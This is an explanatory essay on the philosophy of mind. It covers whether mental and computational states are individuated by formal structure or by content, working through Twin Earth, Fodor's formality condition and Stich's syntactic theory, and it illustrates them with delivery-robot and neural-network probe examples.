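# Identifying the internal states of minds and AI systems by formal structure rather than by content

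## What it means for two internal states to be the same

An internal state is the condition that a mind, a brain or a computing system is in at some moment, such as a person's belief that it is raining or the contents of a computer's memory halfway through a calculation. Anyone who studies such states has to sort them into kinds, which requires a standard for when two states count as the same. Philosophers call the choice of this standard individuation. Some theorists count two states as the same when they mean the same thing, and others when they have the same form, even if they differ in meaning or have none.

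Suppose a company runs two delivery robots in different warehouses, one in Leeds and one in Lyon. Each robot pushes at a door marked 7, and the door does not move. The robot's control system then enters a new state, and the robot turns round and takes a longer route. An engineer asks whether the two control systems are in the same state. If both robots run copies of one hand-written program, she can find the line LOCKED(DOOR7) in each robot's memory. If each robot instead runs a neural network trained separately for its own warehouse, she finds only a long list of numbers in each memory, and the lists do not match.

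### Types, tokens, contents and vehicles

The two robots have two memories, so in one sense there are two states, but the engineer is asking whether they are states of the same kind. Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* introduces this distinction with a note to his daughter, which tells her to remember "homework, homework, homework". The note can correctly be said to contain four words, if every inscription counts, or two, if "remember" and "homework" count once each. A token is one particular occurrence, and a type is the kind that several tokens share. The terms come from the American philosopher C. S. Peirce, who observed in 1906 that a printed page has about twenty occurrences of "the" although English has only one such word. They also apply to mental states. Pain is a type, and this morning's headache is a token of it.

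The robots are in two token states, and asking whether these are the same state means asking whether the tokens belong to one type. But a token belongs to many types at once. A printed "the" is a token of an English word, of a three-letter string and of a patch of black ink. The question therefore has no answer until someone specifies which types matter.

Two more terms, content and vehicle, separate the main candidates. The content of a state is what it represents, and it determines when the state is true or accurate. *The Computational Theory of Mind*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the examples of the belief that Emmanuel Macron is French, which is true only if he is French, and a perception of a red sphere, which is accurate only if a red sphere is there. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that carries the content, such as a pattern of charge in a memory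 chip, a pattern of firing in a group of neurons, or a row of letters. The same row of letters, "pain", means an ache in English and bread in French. A formal property is a property of a vehicle that one can specify without mentioning truth, reference or meaning. Having four letters is a formal property of "pain", but being true of loaves in French is not.

### Four standards applied to the robots

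Judged by content, two states are the same when they represent the same thing. The records in Leeds and Lyon each describe a door in their own city, so they differ in content even though the two memories match character for character. If somebody unlocks the door in Lyon, the Lyon record becomes false but the Leeds record stays true.

The two memories are syntactically the same. A syntactic property is a formal property that a vehicle has as an expression in a system of symbols with rules of combination, and both memories hold the same expression, the symbol LOCKED followed by the symbol DOOR7 in brackets. We can't use this standard to compare the trained networks unless someone can show that their lists of numbers encode expressions with parts, which has long been disputed.

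A state's computational role is the pattern of transitions that produce it and lead from it to other states and outputs. In both warehouses, a failed push produces the state and a detour follows, so the two states share a role. Hilary Putnam introduced a standard of this sort to the philosophy of mind in 1967, under the name of functionalism. He identified each mental state by its interactions with sensory input, motor output and other mental states. An attraction of this view was that creatures made of very different materials could share a state. States with different syntax can have the same role. For example, another programmer might store a locked door as the digits 70 and adjust the rest of the program to match, which would change the expression but preserve its role. Role also depends on how finely one describes the transitions. The two trained networks may both produce a detour after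 a failed push but differ in every step in between.

The geometric standard treats each state as a point in a space and counts two states as the same if they occupy the same position relative to the other states in their systems. An engineer could record the numbers that two networks produce for a locked door, a jammed door and an open one. If "locked" lies the same short distance from "jammed" and the same long distance from "open" in both networks, the two "locked" states occupy the same position, though the numbers themselves differ.

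These standards can give different results even for physical duplicates. The philosopher Frances Egan imagines a visual mechanism, Visua, that uses the slight difference between the images in the two eyes to compute how far away an object is. Its duplicate down to the neurons, Twin Visua, is in surroundings so different that its states do not represent depth. The two are in different states if states are identified by content, but in the same state if they are identified by computational role, because as duplicates they compute the same mathematical function through the same intermediate steps. Egan holds that vision science treats them as computational duplicates and that talk of depth is a gloss on the computation. Tyler Burge argues instead that perceptual psychology identifies states by the shapes, sizes and colours they represent, and has little need for a purely formal description.

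Two states can also have the same content but different forms. In their review *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) point out that the output of the retina already carries information about which object is in view, as does activity in the inferotemporal cortex, much later in the visual pathway. A weighted sum of the neurons' activity can recover some of that information from the cortex, while the signal from the retina needs a good deal of further processing first. If carrying information about an object is enough to represent it, the most permissive notion of representation in the review, then the retinal and cortical states have the same content but different geometry.

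### Rules that operate on shapes

The hope that form could take the place of meaning comes from logic. In *Begriffsschrift* (1879), the German mathematician Gottlob Frege wanted to find out how far arithmetic could proceed by inference alone. He had to keep the chain of inferences free of gaps so that no intuition slipped in unnoticed. He found ordinary language too unwieldy for this, so he devised his own notation.

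Logicians call the procedure formalization. One specifies a language whose expressions a reader can identify by their shapes, then states rules of inference that mention only those shapes, and chooses the rules so that, on the intended reading, they lead from true lines only to true lines. Here is an inference in modern notation rather than Frege's:

```
LOCKED(DOOR7) & DARK(AISLE3)
LOCKED(DOOR7)
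```

One rule of inference lets us take a line with "&" between two expressions and write the left-hand expression as a new line. Someone who knew neither English nor logic could follow it. If "&" means "and", the new line must be true whenever the original is. If "&" means "or", the rule still applies to exactly the same shapes, but it can lead from a truth to a falsehood. In a warehouse with a dark aisle and an unlocked door, for example, it leads from "the aisle is lit & the door is unlocked", which is true, to "the aisle is lit", which is false. So we can state the rule without mentioning meanings, but we need them to say whether it preserves truth. Frege, too, treated his signs as meaningful. He explained in the preface to *Begriffsschrift* that he left out whatever had no significance for inference, and he called what remained "conceptual content".

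In 1936 Alan Turing described an idealized device that only follows rules of this kind. A Turing machine has an unlimited tape divided into cells, each blank or filled with one symbol from a finite alphabet, and a head that reads one cell at a time. The machine is always in one of finitely many states, and a finite table of instructions determines what it does next. In the format given in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, each instruction lists the current state, the symbol on the cell, the symbol to write, the direction in which to move, and the next state. A few instructions, none of which mentions negation, are enough to negate a sentence letter. On reading P, the machine moves left and enters state 1. In state 1, if the cell is blank, it writes "~", the logician's sign for "not", so that the tape reads ~P. If the cell already contains "~", the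 machine erases it.

Turing required only that his symbols be finite in number and that the machine be able to write and erase them. State 1 of the machine is whatever condition of the device makes the instructions for state 1 apply and, unlike a symbol, it has no shape or inscription. This makes it an especially clear example of a state identified by its computational role.

Frege's and Turing's work together showed how a machine with well-chosen rules could derive true conclusions from true premises by responding only to the shapes of its symbols, not to their meanings. The philosopher John Haugeland summarized the idea in the slogan that if you take care of the syntax, the semantics will take care of itself. In 1980, Jerry Fodor turned the idea into a constraint on psychology, the "formality condition", under which mental processes operate on mental symbols only through their formal properties.

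### Twin Earth

Sorting states by form and sorting them by meaning can give different results. The best-known argument for this is in Putnam (1975), *The meaning of 'meaning'*, which begins by distinguishing narrow from wide psychological states. A person can be in a narrow state whatever else exists. Being jealous of someone, in the ordinary sense, is a wide state because the other person must exist. More generally, a system's narrow properties depend only on what is inside it, while its wide properties also depend on its surroundings or history.

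Putnam argued against a pair of assumptions that he found throughout the theory of meaning. The first is that knowing the meaning of a word is being in a certain psychological state, which Putnam takes in the narrow sense. The second is that the meaning of a word determines its extension, the set of things the word is true of. Together they imply that if two speakers are in the same narrow state, their words have the same extension.

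His counterexample is Twin Earth, a planet just like Earth except that the liquid in its lakes and taps is a different compound, which he calls XYZ. XYZ is indistinguishable from water at normal temperatures and pressures, and the year is 1750, before chemists could have distinguished them. Oscar1 on Earth and Oscar2 on Twin Earth are alike in appearance, feelings and inner monologue, and both use the word "water". But Oscar1's word is true of H2O, while Oscar2's is true of XYZ. Since they are in the same narrow state and their words have different extensions, at least one of the two assumptions must be false.

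One can object that in 1750 the word "water" might have covered both liquids, since either Oscar would have applied it to either. Putnam answers that speakers used "water" for whatever is the same liquid as the stuff around them, and that scientists have to discover what counts as the same liquid. On this view, an Earthling of 1750 who called a glass of XYZ "water" would have been mistaken, though no one alive then could have corrected the mistake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content* mentions a small flaw in the story, which is that human bodies are mostly water, so the two Oscars cannot be exact duplicates. Putnam's other examples avoid this flaw, including one in which the metals aluminum and molybdenum have switched places and so have their names.

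Putnam's argument was about words. Colin McGinn and Burge extended it to thoughts, so that Oscar1 believes that water is wet and Oscar2, who has never come across water, does not. Gabriel Segal disagrees, citing concepts of kinds that do not exist, such as phlogiston. People reasoned with that concept and acted on it although it referred to nothing, which suggests that the content that explains reasoning and action does not depend on the environment. Others take a more moderate view, on which many beliefs have both a wide content, which the Oscars do not share, and a narrow content, which they do. For the hand-written program, the narrow content might be something like "the door marked 7 in this building is locked".

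Narrow content depends only on what is inside the system, but it differs from syntactic form because it can be true or false of a situation. Most parties to the debate agree that syntactic properties are also fixed by what is inside, and therefore that Oscar and his Twin Earth duplicate go through the same formal operations. Anyone who accepts this and also accepts wide content must accept that content can vary while form stays the same.

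### States that arrive without labels

In this report, a neural network is a large number of simple units arranged in layers. Each unit holds a number, its activation. To compute it, the network multiplies the activations of the units feeding into that unit by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a fixed function to the sum. The input layer receives the data, the output layer delivers the answer, and the units between them are called hidden units. A layer's activation vector is the list of its units' activations on one input. For a layer with two units, this vector is a point on a plane, and for a layer with a thousand units, it is a point in a thousand-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a fixed proportion in which the activations change together.

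Suppose, unrealistically, that the two robots' networks each have a hidden layer of two units, with these activation vectors:

| Situation | Leeds | Lyon |
|---|---|---|
| Door locked | (3, 0) | (0, 3) |
| Door jammed | (3, 1) | (1, 3) |
| Door open | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The two networks use different vectors for a locked door, but the distances between states are the same. In both networks, "locked" is 1 away from "jammed" and 3 away from "open", and "jammed" is √10, or about 3.2, away from "open". The only difference is that the two units have swapped roles. Real networks never match this neatly, and researchers have devised several measures of how closely they match.

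A probe is a small classifier trained to read a property off activation vectors. The simplest kind measures how far each vector extends along a chosen direction and reports the property as present if the result is above a threshold. In Leeds, a probe for blocked doors could use the activation of the first unit with a threshold of 1.5. It would classify all three doors correctly, with scores of 3 for locked, 3 for jammed and 0 for open. In Lyon, the same probe scores 0, 1 and 0 and detects no blocked doors, although a new probe on the second unit would work there. Even a probe that works does not show that the system uses the information it reads. Baker and colleagues distinguish the information a state carries, and how easily a decoder can extract it, from how the system uses it. A rat's brain might carry easily decodable information about the texture of a maze's walls that has no effect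 on where the rat goes.

In the hand-written program, a programmer chose the symbol LOCKED, and the engineer can ask him what he meant by it. By contrast, the usual training algorithms adjust a network's weights to shrink the difference between its outputs and the target outputs, and no step assigns a meaning to a hidden unit or a direction. The choice of standard therefore matters in practice to people who work on AI systems. A developer who retrains a model may want to know whether a state she could detect in the old version is still there in the new one. She can compare the vectors' geometry and trace their computational roles straight away, but any claim about content needs an interpretation that somebody has to supply and defend. Someone who saw the six vectors in the table but not the column of situations could establish that the two patterns match without knowing that they had anything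 to do with doors.

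## Fodor and Stich on form without content, 1980–1983

In 1980 Jerry Fodor, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued that a science of how thoughts cause behaviour should classify them without asking whether they are true or what they refer to. An engineer who matches two patterns of activation without knowing that they concern doors is doing something close to this. Fodor still wanted to keep content, and he expected a classification by form to preserve nearly all the differences in content that matter to behaviour. In 1983 the philosopher Stephen Stich agreed that psychology should classify by form, but he denied that such a classification would also capture content, and he concluded that the science should do without content.

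### The representational and computational theories of mind

Fodor (1980), in *Methodological solipsism considered as a research strategy in cognitive psychology*, starts from the representational theory of mind, which he thought most cognitive psychologists of the time held. On this theory, to think that Marvin is melancholy is to stand in a certain relation to a mental representation with the content that Marvin is melancholy. Psychologists can then distinguish mental states by the content of the representation or by the person's relation to it. Thinking that Marvin is melancholy differs in content from thinking that it sometimes snows in Cincinnati. It differs from hoping or doubting that Marvin is melancholy because the person bears a different relation to the same representation. As far as this theory goes, content may be the only thing that distinguishes one belief from another.

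The computational theory of mind is stronger. It adds that mental processes operate on these representations much as a Turing machine operates on its tape, and that they respond only to the representations' formal properties. The second claim is the formality condition. In the full text of the paper, which appears in Haugeland's anthology *Mind Design*, Fodor compares working memory to the tape and the senses to devices he calls oracles, which occasionally write something on the tape about the surroundings. The environment can affect the computation only through the form of what the oracles write. If a malicious demon with a typewriter replaced the senses and typed the same symbols, every later step would be the same.

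Fodor concludes from the two theories that two mental states involving the same person and the same relation, such as believing, can be of different types only if their representations differ in form. For example, suppose that Peter's thought that Sam is silly makes him do one thing, and his thought that Sally is depressed makes him do another. If his mental processes respond only to form, they can treat the two thoughts differently only if the two representations differ in form.

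Fodor holds that two thoughts can differ in content only if they also differ in form, but he does not make content irrelevant to which state someone is in. Peter's two thoughts differ in what they are about, and Fodor allows that representations influence behaviour in virtue of their content. The formality condition explains how they could, because every difference in content that affects what Peter does comes with a difference in form.

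Thoughts can differ in form but have the same content. In Fodor's example, one person thinks "I'm sick" and a friend thinks of him "he's sick". They use different words, but by one ordinary standard they are thinking the same thing.

### What the formality condition excludes

Not all formal operations are syntactic. Fodor's example is rotating a mental image. An image of a chair has no grammar, but someone could specify a quarter turn of it exactly without mentioning what it depicts. So the formality condition alone does not require mental representations to be sentences. By the same definition, the distances between a neural network's activation vectors are formal properties, whether or not the vectors encode anything with a syntax.

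Fodor defines formality by what it excludes: truth, reference, meaning and any other semantic properties. He admits that he cannot complete the definition, because nobody has a full list of semantic properties, and he leaves the notion "intuitive and metaphoric". This makes some cases hard to decide. For example, a state that occurs only when a door is locked carries information about locked doors, but it is unclear whether carrying information is a semantic property.

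Fodor still thought the formality condition clear enough to have striking consequences. Nobody can know something false, so whether a person knows that a door is locked depends partly on whether it is locked. Since truth is a semantic property, a psychology that meets the condition can study belief but not knowledge. It cannot study seeing either, because nobody can see what is not there. Macbeth hallucinated a dagger. If a real dagger had given him the same representation, he would have seen one, but his mental processes would have been the same. A formal psychology therefore classifies the hallucination and the perception as the same type of mental state.

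Fodor claimed that researchers already worked this way, and he cited as evidence a program that the computer scientist Terry Winograd described in 1971. A user could type instructions and questions about a set of simulated geometric blocks in more or less ordinary English. The program arranged the blocks as instructed, made simple plans for reaching a requested layout, and reported on the current and earlier states of the scene. The programmer had set up the machine's memory as it would have been if there were real blocks for it to perceive and move.

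Fodor describes this program as having beliefs, all of them false, and compares it to a computer "which dreams that it's a robot". Their falsehood makes no difference to the processing. If a camera and a mechanical arm had supplied the same data from a table of real blocks, the beliefs would have been true and the program would have run through the same steps.

Fodor's second example is a machine that answers questions about baseball. Asked which National League pitcher has won the most games since Dizzy Dean, it prints that Robin Roberts won 28. Fodor denies that the machine has referred to Roberts. The programmer may interpret the printout as a statement about him, but the machine has no access to that interpretation. This is hard to reconcile with the first example, because if symbols refer to nothing until a programmer interprets them, Winograd's program had no beliefs about blocks, true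 or false. But the argument needs only the premise that truth and reference make no difference to the steps of a computation, and both examples support that.

Fodor calls the resulting policy methodological solipsism, a phrase he took from Putnam. Solipsism is the doctrine that nothing exists outside one's own mind, but the methodological version only advises psychologists to describe mental processes without reference to anything outside the mind. Fodor is sure that Roberts won 28 games and that he himself knows it, but he doubts that a science of mental processes can use the fact that he knows it.

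### Explaining what people do

The formality condition concerns mental processes, so Fodor needs a further argument to show that psychologists should also classify mental states by their form. He bases it on how people explain behaviour. Suppose John wants to meet the girl next door. If "the girl next door" is how John himself thinks of her, we can predict that he will call on his neighbour. If the phrase only picks out the person he wants to meet, he may believe that she lives in Latvia and so have no reason to knock next door. Philosophers call the first reading opaque and the second transparent. The opaque reading is the one that helps us predict what John will do, because it describes the representation he acts on.

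Oedipus wanted to marry Jocasta, who was his mother, so on the transparent reading this was the same state as wanting to marry his mother. But he courted her while thinking of her as Jocasta, and catastrophe followed when he came to think of her as his mother. To explain what he did, psychologists have to separate states that a classification by reference would group together. A formal classification can separate them if the two representations of Jocasta differ in form, but it cannot group them by their shared reference, because the form of two expressions doesn't guarantee that they refer to the same person.

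Form and opaque content do not match perfectly. Suppose Sam and Misha each believe themselves to be ill, and only Sam is right. We would ordinarily say they have different beliefs, since one is true and the other false. On a formal classification they have the same belief, since both think "I'm ill". This pair does not strictly refute Fodor's principle, which compared beliefs within one person. But psychologists compare different people, whose beliefs can have the same form and differ in ordinary content.

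Fodor acknowledges the problem. He points out that we also need a sense in which Sam and Misha believe the same thing, to explain why they behave alike. He recommends using both classifications, one partly semantic and one entirely functional, but then sets the first aside and relies on the second for the rest of the paper. Overall, he claims that classifying states by content is compatible with the formality condition "plus or minus a bit".

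The state that Sam and Misha share is narrow in Putnam's sense. Fodor equates narrow psychological states with those that a psychologist identifies in accordance with the formality condition. His early view thus joined syntactic types to narrow contents. Sam and Misha have the same expression in their heads, so they also share whatever part of content does not depend on who or what a thought is about. The same is true of Oscar and his duplicate on Twin Earth. In *Psychosemantics* (1987), Fodor developed this into a theory on which a thought's narrow content and the thinker's surroundings together determine its ordinary content. He abandoned narrow content in *The Elm and the Expert* (1994).

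If computational psychology does not explain how thoughts relate to the things they are about, another science might, which Fodor calls naturalistic psychology. He accepts that it is possible in principle but expects that nobody will ever be able to carry it out. A law connecting thoughts about salt with salt, for example, would have to describe salt in terms that can appear in scientific laws, such as "NaCl" rather than "what Granny likes with her herring". Chemists supplied "NaCl", but no science has yet supplied an equivalent for most of the things people think about, so naturalistic psychologists would have to wait until all the other sciences had finished. The linguist Leonard Bloomfield had argued in 1933 that scientific definitions of word meanings faced the same delay.

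Fodor's argument depends on its demand that psychologists first describe the objects of thought in the vocabulary of physics. Ecologists study how foxes depend on rabbits without first describing rabbits that way. Fodor would need to show why a psychologist who studies thoughts about rabbits could not do the same.

### Stich's replicas

Stich had already drawn a harsher conclusion from cases like that of Sam and Misha. In *Autonomous Psychology and the Belief-Desire Thesis* (1978), he imagines a technology that copies people atom for atom. He proposes a principle of psychological autonomy, which holds that a person and his replica must share every property that a scientific psychology uses to explain behaviour. More generally, the principle holds that these properties supervene on an organism's current, internal, physical properties, which means that two organisms cannot differ in the former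 unless they also differ in the latter. On this principle, psychologists may ignore a person's history and surroundings except for the traces these have left inside.

The principle excludes many of the same states as the formality condition. A man who watched the Watergate hearings may remember them, but his newly made replica can only seem to remember them. Jones writes in an exam that there is no greatest prime number. He would have written the same answer if the person who told him had only been guessing, but he would not have known it was true. Stich treats knowing and remembering as hybrids of a purely psychological state and a further fact about truth or history, and he holds that only the psychological part helps explain what Jones writes.

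Stich argues that belief fails the same test, even though it may seem to be the purely psychological part. He believes, correctly, that he has tasted a 1962 Château d'Yquem, and says so when asked. His replica gives the same answer, but it has only just come into existence and has never tasted any wine, so its belief is false. Stich assumes that a true belief and a false one cannot be the same belief. It follows that he and his replica believe different things, although by the autonomy principle they share every property that explains behaviour. Having this belief is therefore not an explanatory property, and Stich thinks the same holds for a great many beliefs.

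Fodor responded to this sort of case by keeping two classifications, while Stich kept only the one that groups replicas together. Stich gave little support for the autonomy principle itself. In *Narrow Content Meets Fat Syntax*, an essay in his collected papers, Stich (2011) recalls that he had thought the principle intuitively obvious and widely shared, though several critics, including Burge, later rejected it.

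### Shape, causal role and content

In *From Folk Psychology to Cognitive Science* (1983), Stich asked what it would take for two people to have the same sentence in their heads. In the third chapter, *Beliefs as Mental Sentences*, he imagines that everyone has a tiny screen inside the head on which their beliefs appear as English sentences. Otto speaks only German. When it begins to snow, his screen shows "It's raining", and when it shows "It's snowing", he opens his umbrella. It also shows "Rain is white". To express the belief that appears as "It's raining", Otto says "Es schneit", which is German for "It's snowing". He clearly believes that it is snowing, so we would misidentify his belief if we went by the shapes of the letters, a purely formal property.

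Two other standards give the right result. By a content standard, two tokens are of the same type if they have the same meaning or the same truth conditions. By what Stich calls a narrow causal standard, they are of the same type if they have the same potential causal connections with stimuli, other mental states and behaviour. This is a strict version of computational role, since it includes connections that have never been active. Stich once inferred that Socrates was mortal from his beliefs that Socrates was a man and that all men are mortal. Otto may never have heard of Socrates, but he can still share the belief that all men are mortal, as long as he would draw the same conclusion if he acquired the missing premise.

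Fodor expected the causal and content standards to sort states in almost the same way. Stich argued that they often sort them differently, and his clearest example is a woman he knew as a child.

### Mrs T

Mrs T worked for Stich's family. Stich (1983), in *Some Evidence Against Narrow Causal Accounts of Belief*, relates that she followed politics closely as a young woman, and that the assassination of President William McKinley in 1901 shocked her. In her seventies she began to lose her memory, at first forgetting recent events, such as where she had left her knitting. Later she could not say what a president does or who George Washington was. Some weeks before her death, someone asked her what had happened to McKinley, and she replied that he had been assassinated. But she did not know whether he was alive or dead, what an assassination is, or what dying is. She could not say whether she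 had died herself. Asked again about McKinley, she repeated that he was assassinated.

Stich asked people whether Mrs T still believed at that time that McKinley was assassinated, and almost all of them said no. The narrow causal standard gives the opposite answer. Stich assumes for simplicity that the illness had erased her memories and left her reasoning intact, as if someone had wiped most of the sentences from her screen. The one that remains, "McKinley was assassinated", has kept its causal potential, because it would interact with the missing sentences just as it used to if somebody restored them. The standard therefore counts her as being in the same state as before her illness.

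Stich bases the verdict that she no longer holds the belief on an informal survey about an idealized patient, and he says he would be uncomfortable resting his case on such intuitions alone. In another of his examples, Tom, a young man of the 1980s, has picked up a few facts about Dwight Eisenhower, whom he knows only as "Ike". Dick, a young man in Victorian England, has heard the same few things about one Reginald Angell-James, whose friends also called him "Ike". Both say that Ike was some kind of politician who played golf a lot. Their mental sentences have the same causal potential, but most people say that the two men have different beliefs, because the beliefs are about different people. Stich reports that one noted psychologist had the opposite intuition.

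Common sense can also draw fewer distinctions than the causal standard. Suppose Helen Keller, who was deaf and blind, and a person with normal sight and hearing both learn that there is a cat in the next room. We would naturally say they have acquired the same belief. But the perceptions that could lead to that belief differ greatly between them, so their beliefs belong to different types by the narrow causal standard.

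### Belief reports and the speaker's own state

Stich (1983), in *A Content Theory of Belief*, offers an account of ordinary belief reports that would explain all these judgments. On this account, we describe other people's beliefs by comparing them with beliefs that we have or might have. When a speaker says, "Andrea believes that lead floats on mercury," the speaker utters the words "lead floats on mercury" as play-acting, without asserting them, and claims that Andrea is in a state similar to the one that would normally lead the speaker to assert them.

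Two beliefs can be similar in three main ways: they can have similar causal patterns, they can be surrounded by similar beliefs (which Stich calls ideological similarity), or the words people would use to express them can refer to the same things. Mrs T's state matches a healthy speaker's in its causal pattern, but she has hardly any of the surrounding beliefs. Tom's and Dick's beliefs match in causal pattern and surrounding beliefs but differ in reference.

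How much each respect of similarity matters depends on the context. Suppose two quiz-show producers are discussing little Alice, who can recite "E = mc²" but knows no physics. One suggests the equation as the answer to the grand-prize question, and the other objects that she already knows it, which sounds right. If the producers were discussing whether Alice could use the equation to solve a problem, we would say that she does not believe it. Stich compares this with asking whether the Soviet Union is more like Canada or Cuba, where the answer depends on whether the conversation is about climate or politics. Similarity also comes in degrees. Mrs T's state gradually became less like that of the people describing her, so there was no moment at which she stopped believing that McKinley was assassinated.

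Stich supports this account with experiments in which people took longer to judge that a chicken is a bird than that a robin is. The results suggest that people classify things partly by their similarity to a typical example. He acknowledges that none of this work bears directly on belief reports. His account is a hypothesis about how people talk, and he defends it chiefly by showing that it fits the examples.

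If the hypothesis is correct, whether it is right to say that Mrs T believes that McKinley was assassinated depends partly on who is speaking and what they are interested in. A speaker who had lost the same memories would resemble her more closely and might ascribe the belief without hesitation, even though nothing in her brain would have changed. Stich holds that beliefs identified in this way have "no role to play in a mature cognitive science".

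### The Syntactic Theory of the Mind

Stich proposed to replace theories that identify mental states by content with the Syntactic Theory of the Mind. A psychologist who follows it pairs each cognitive state with an expression in an abstract formal language. The formal relations among the expressions must mirror the causal relations among the states, and must help describe how the states arise from stimuli and lead to behaviour. The psychologist does not need to interpret the expressions.

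A law of inference illustrates the difference. In terms of belief, the law might be that anyone who believes a conditional and its "if" part tends to infer the "then" part. A syntactic version would be that anyone with one state paired with "P → Q" and another paired with "P" tends to enter a state paired with "Q", whatever expressions replace P and Q.

Suppose a friend tells Mrs T that if McKinley was assassinated, then Theodore Roosevelt became president. If her reasoning is intact, as Stich assumes, she will say that Roosevelt became president. The syntactic law covers this inference, but the law about belief doesn't if she no longer believes that McKinley was assassinated, even though she reasons from premises to conclusion in the same way as everyone else. Stich held that syntactic theories can capture more generalizations than theories based on content. Egan (1989) rejects this claim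 and maintains that syntactic theories cannot explain many regularities in behaviour that content-based theories explain easily.

Fodor also thought that the interactions of mental states depend on their form. But in his psychology the laws concern beliefs and desires with particular contents, and formal operations explain how those laws come to hold. Stich leaves content out of the laws themselves. A psychologist who uses his theory has no reason to ask whether Mrs T's remaining state is about McKinley, somebody else or nothing. As Stich later emphasized, his official thesis was only that a serious scientific psychology should not use the ordinary notions of belief and desire. He did not conclude that mental states lack truth conditions or that nobody has beliefs.

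### From formal processes to formal types

Stich could not see how Fodor could hold both that psychological laws apply to states because of their content and that mental operations depend only on nonsemantic properties. Devitt (1991), in *Why Fodor Can't Have It Both Ways*, calls this Stich's puzzle. The puzzle rests on the tempting inference that if mental processes respond only to form, scientists should classify mental states by form.

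The inference is not valid as it stands, because knowing what a mechanism responds to tells us which differences can change what it does, but not which differences matter for every other purpose. For example, a vending machine responds only to the size, weight and metal of a coin, but a shopkeeper who empties the machine sorts the coins by value, and puts an old coin in the same pile as a new one of a different weight if they are worth the same.

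Fodor replied, roughly, that laws about content can hold because of mechanisms that respond to syntax. He compared them to the generalization that tall parents have tall children, which is more or less a law even though the explanation of how it works mentions only genes, not height. In an unpublished paper that Devitt quotes, Fodor added that states covered by one psychological law may differ a good deal in their syntax, since different computations can have similar psychological effects. Classifying states by syntax would then separate states that fall under the same law.

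Stich can partly answer the point about scattering. His narrow causal standard ignores how a system writes its symbols, so it would count LOCKED in one robot and 70 in another as the same state if they play the same causal role. But when causal roles match only roughly, as with Helen Keller and a person with normal sight and hearing, a strict causal standard separates states that a law about belief would group together.

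Devitt thinks Fodor's reply is too easy, because anyone could protect a discredited theory by claiming that it describes a different level from its successor. He therefore sets two conditions. The higher-level theory must explain something that the lower-level one does not, and its properties must either reduce to lower-level properties or be implemented in them, as pain is implemented in brain states. He judges that Fodor's view meets neither condition.

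The Twin Earth case supports Devitt on the second condition. If Oscar and his duplicate can be formally identical but differ in wide content, then form alone cannot implement wide content. It could implement at most content that the two share.

The first condition is easier to satisfy, at least if the theory has to explain success as well as movement. Once somebody unlocks the door in Lyon, the delivery robot's detour there wastes time, while the detour in Leeds is still necessary. The two robots' records are identical in form, so their form can't explain this difference, but it is easily explained by the Lyon record being false and the Leeds record being true.

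Fodor and Stich could reply that this falls outside psychology. Fodor says that no science explains everything under every description. But then the inference from formal processes to formal types needs a further premise, that psychologists should explain only what a person would have in common with a replica. This is roughly Stich's autonomy principle. Someone who wants to know why plans succeed, or how people come to know things, has no reason to accept that restriction.

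Even with the extra premise, it does not follow that psychologists must drop content. Replicas share their narrow contents, if there are such things, so a psychology of narrow content would respect the autonomy principle. Stich's argument about similarity to the speaker does not rule out such a psychology either, because that argument concerns belief reports in ordinary English, and a theorist could define a technical notion of content that does not vary with the speaker. In his later essay, Stich sets aside whether narrow content is really a kind of content and argues that psychologists who sorted mental states by Fodor's version of it would be unable to state many of their generalizations.

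## What makes two symbols the same symbol, 1983–2011

Fodor and Stich both proposed to classify mental states by their syntax, which requires a standard for when two symbols are the same symbol. Grammar alone cannot provide that standard. Ludwig and Schneider (2008), in *Fodor's Challenge to the Classical Computational Theory of Mind*, point out that if simple symbols differed only in grammatical category, every noun in the language of thought (the supposed system of mental symbols) would be the same noun, and a thinker could not distinguish dogs from trees. A thinker also needs different symbols for "Cicero" and "Tully", two names for one Roman, because someone can believe that Cicero was an orator without believing that Tully was.

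Suppose that two delivery robots, A and B, run programs by different programmers, and that both programs use a symbol K. Robot A has three rules for K, where n is the number of a door:

1. If a push at door n fails, write K(n) in memory.
2. If K(n) is in memory and the planned route uses door n, plan a detour.
3. If a push at door n succeeds, erase K(n).

Robot B has the same three rules and one more: if K(n) is in memory, ask the caretaker for the key to door n. Whether A and B have the same symbol depends on what makes something a K.

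### Physical shape

One answer is that two symbols are the same if they have the same shape. A machine can respond to a symbol only through its physical features, and "shape" here means whichever feature the machine responds to, such as a pattern of voltages. Aydede (1993), in *Syntax, Content and Functionalism*, calls this a quasi-physical standard. In a note to a later draft, Aydede explains that things made of different materials can share a shape, since someone can draw the letter A in sand or press it into wax.

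Shape works well for identifying symbols within a single mind, and Crane (1990) explains why in *The Language of Thought*. The English sentence "Flying planes can be dangerous" has one shape but two grammatical structures, since it can be about piloting planes or about planes in flight. We resolve the ambiguity by saying which of the two thoughts the speaker means. Crane argues that the thought itself cannot be ambiguous, so within one language of thought, any difference in syntax comes with a difference in shape.

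Shape is a poor guide to whether symbols in different minds are the same, as Stich's example of Otto and his inner screen showed. Crane points out that "The pope likes fish" has the same syntax in capitals as in small letters, and he allows that different people may use different shapes for the same syntactic property.

Identifying symbols by shape also doesn't settle which physical features matter. We can describe a stored symbol's temperature and chemical composition without mentioning meaning, but neither is part of its syntax. Devitt accuses Fodor of conflating syntactic properties with "brute physical" ones, which someone could detect by examining a token on its own. Fodor's wording gives some basis for the charge, since Crane quotes him as equating syntactic encoding with "representation by intrinsic features".

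Stich agrees with Devitt that syntactic properties are relational. He thinks the popular picture of sentences stored in a "belief box" is misleading because it suggests that we could open the box and read off the sentences' syntax. If an engineer copied K(7) into a part of memory that no rule applies to, the copy would have the right shape but none of a K's effects. Fodor can accept this and still hold that symbols have their effects because of their shapes. Robot A responds to K because of K's voltages, but those voltages count as a K only because the program has rules for them.

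### Skinny and fat syntax

Stich's own standard was causal role, and in his later essay he distinguishes two versions of it. Skinny syntax includes only a state's interactions with other internal states, while fat syntax also includes its connections with stimuli and behaviour. Stich says he had always meant the fat version. If another robot detects blocked doors with a camera but otherwise treats K as robot A does, the symbols in the two robots have the same skinny syntax but different fat syntax.

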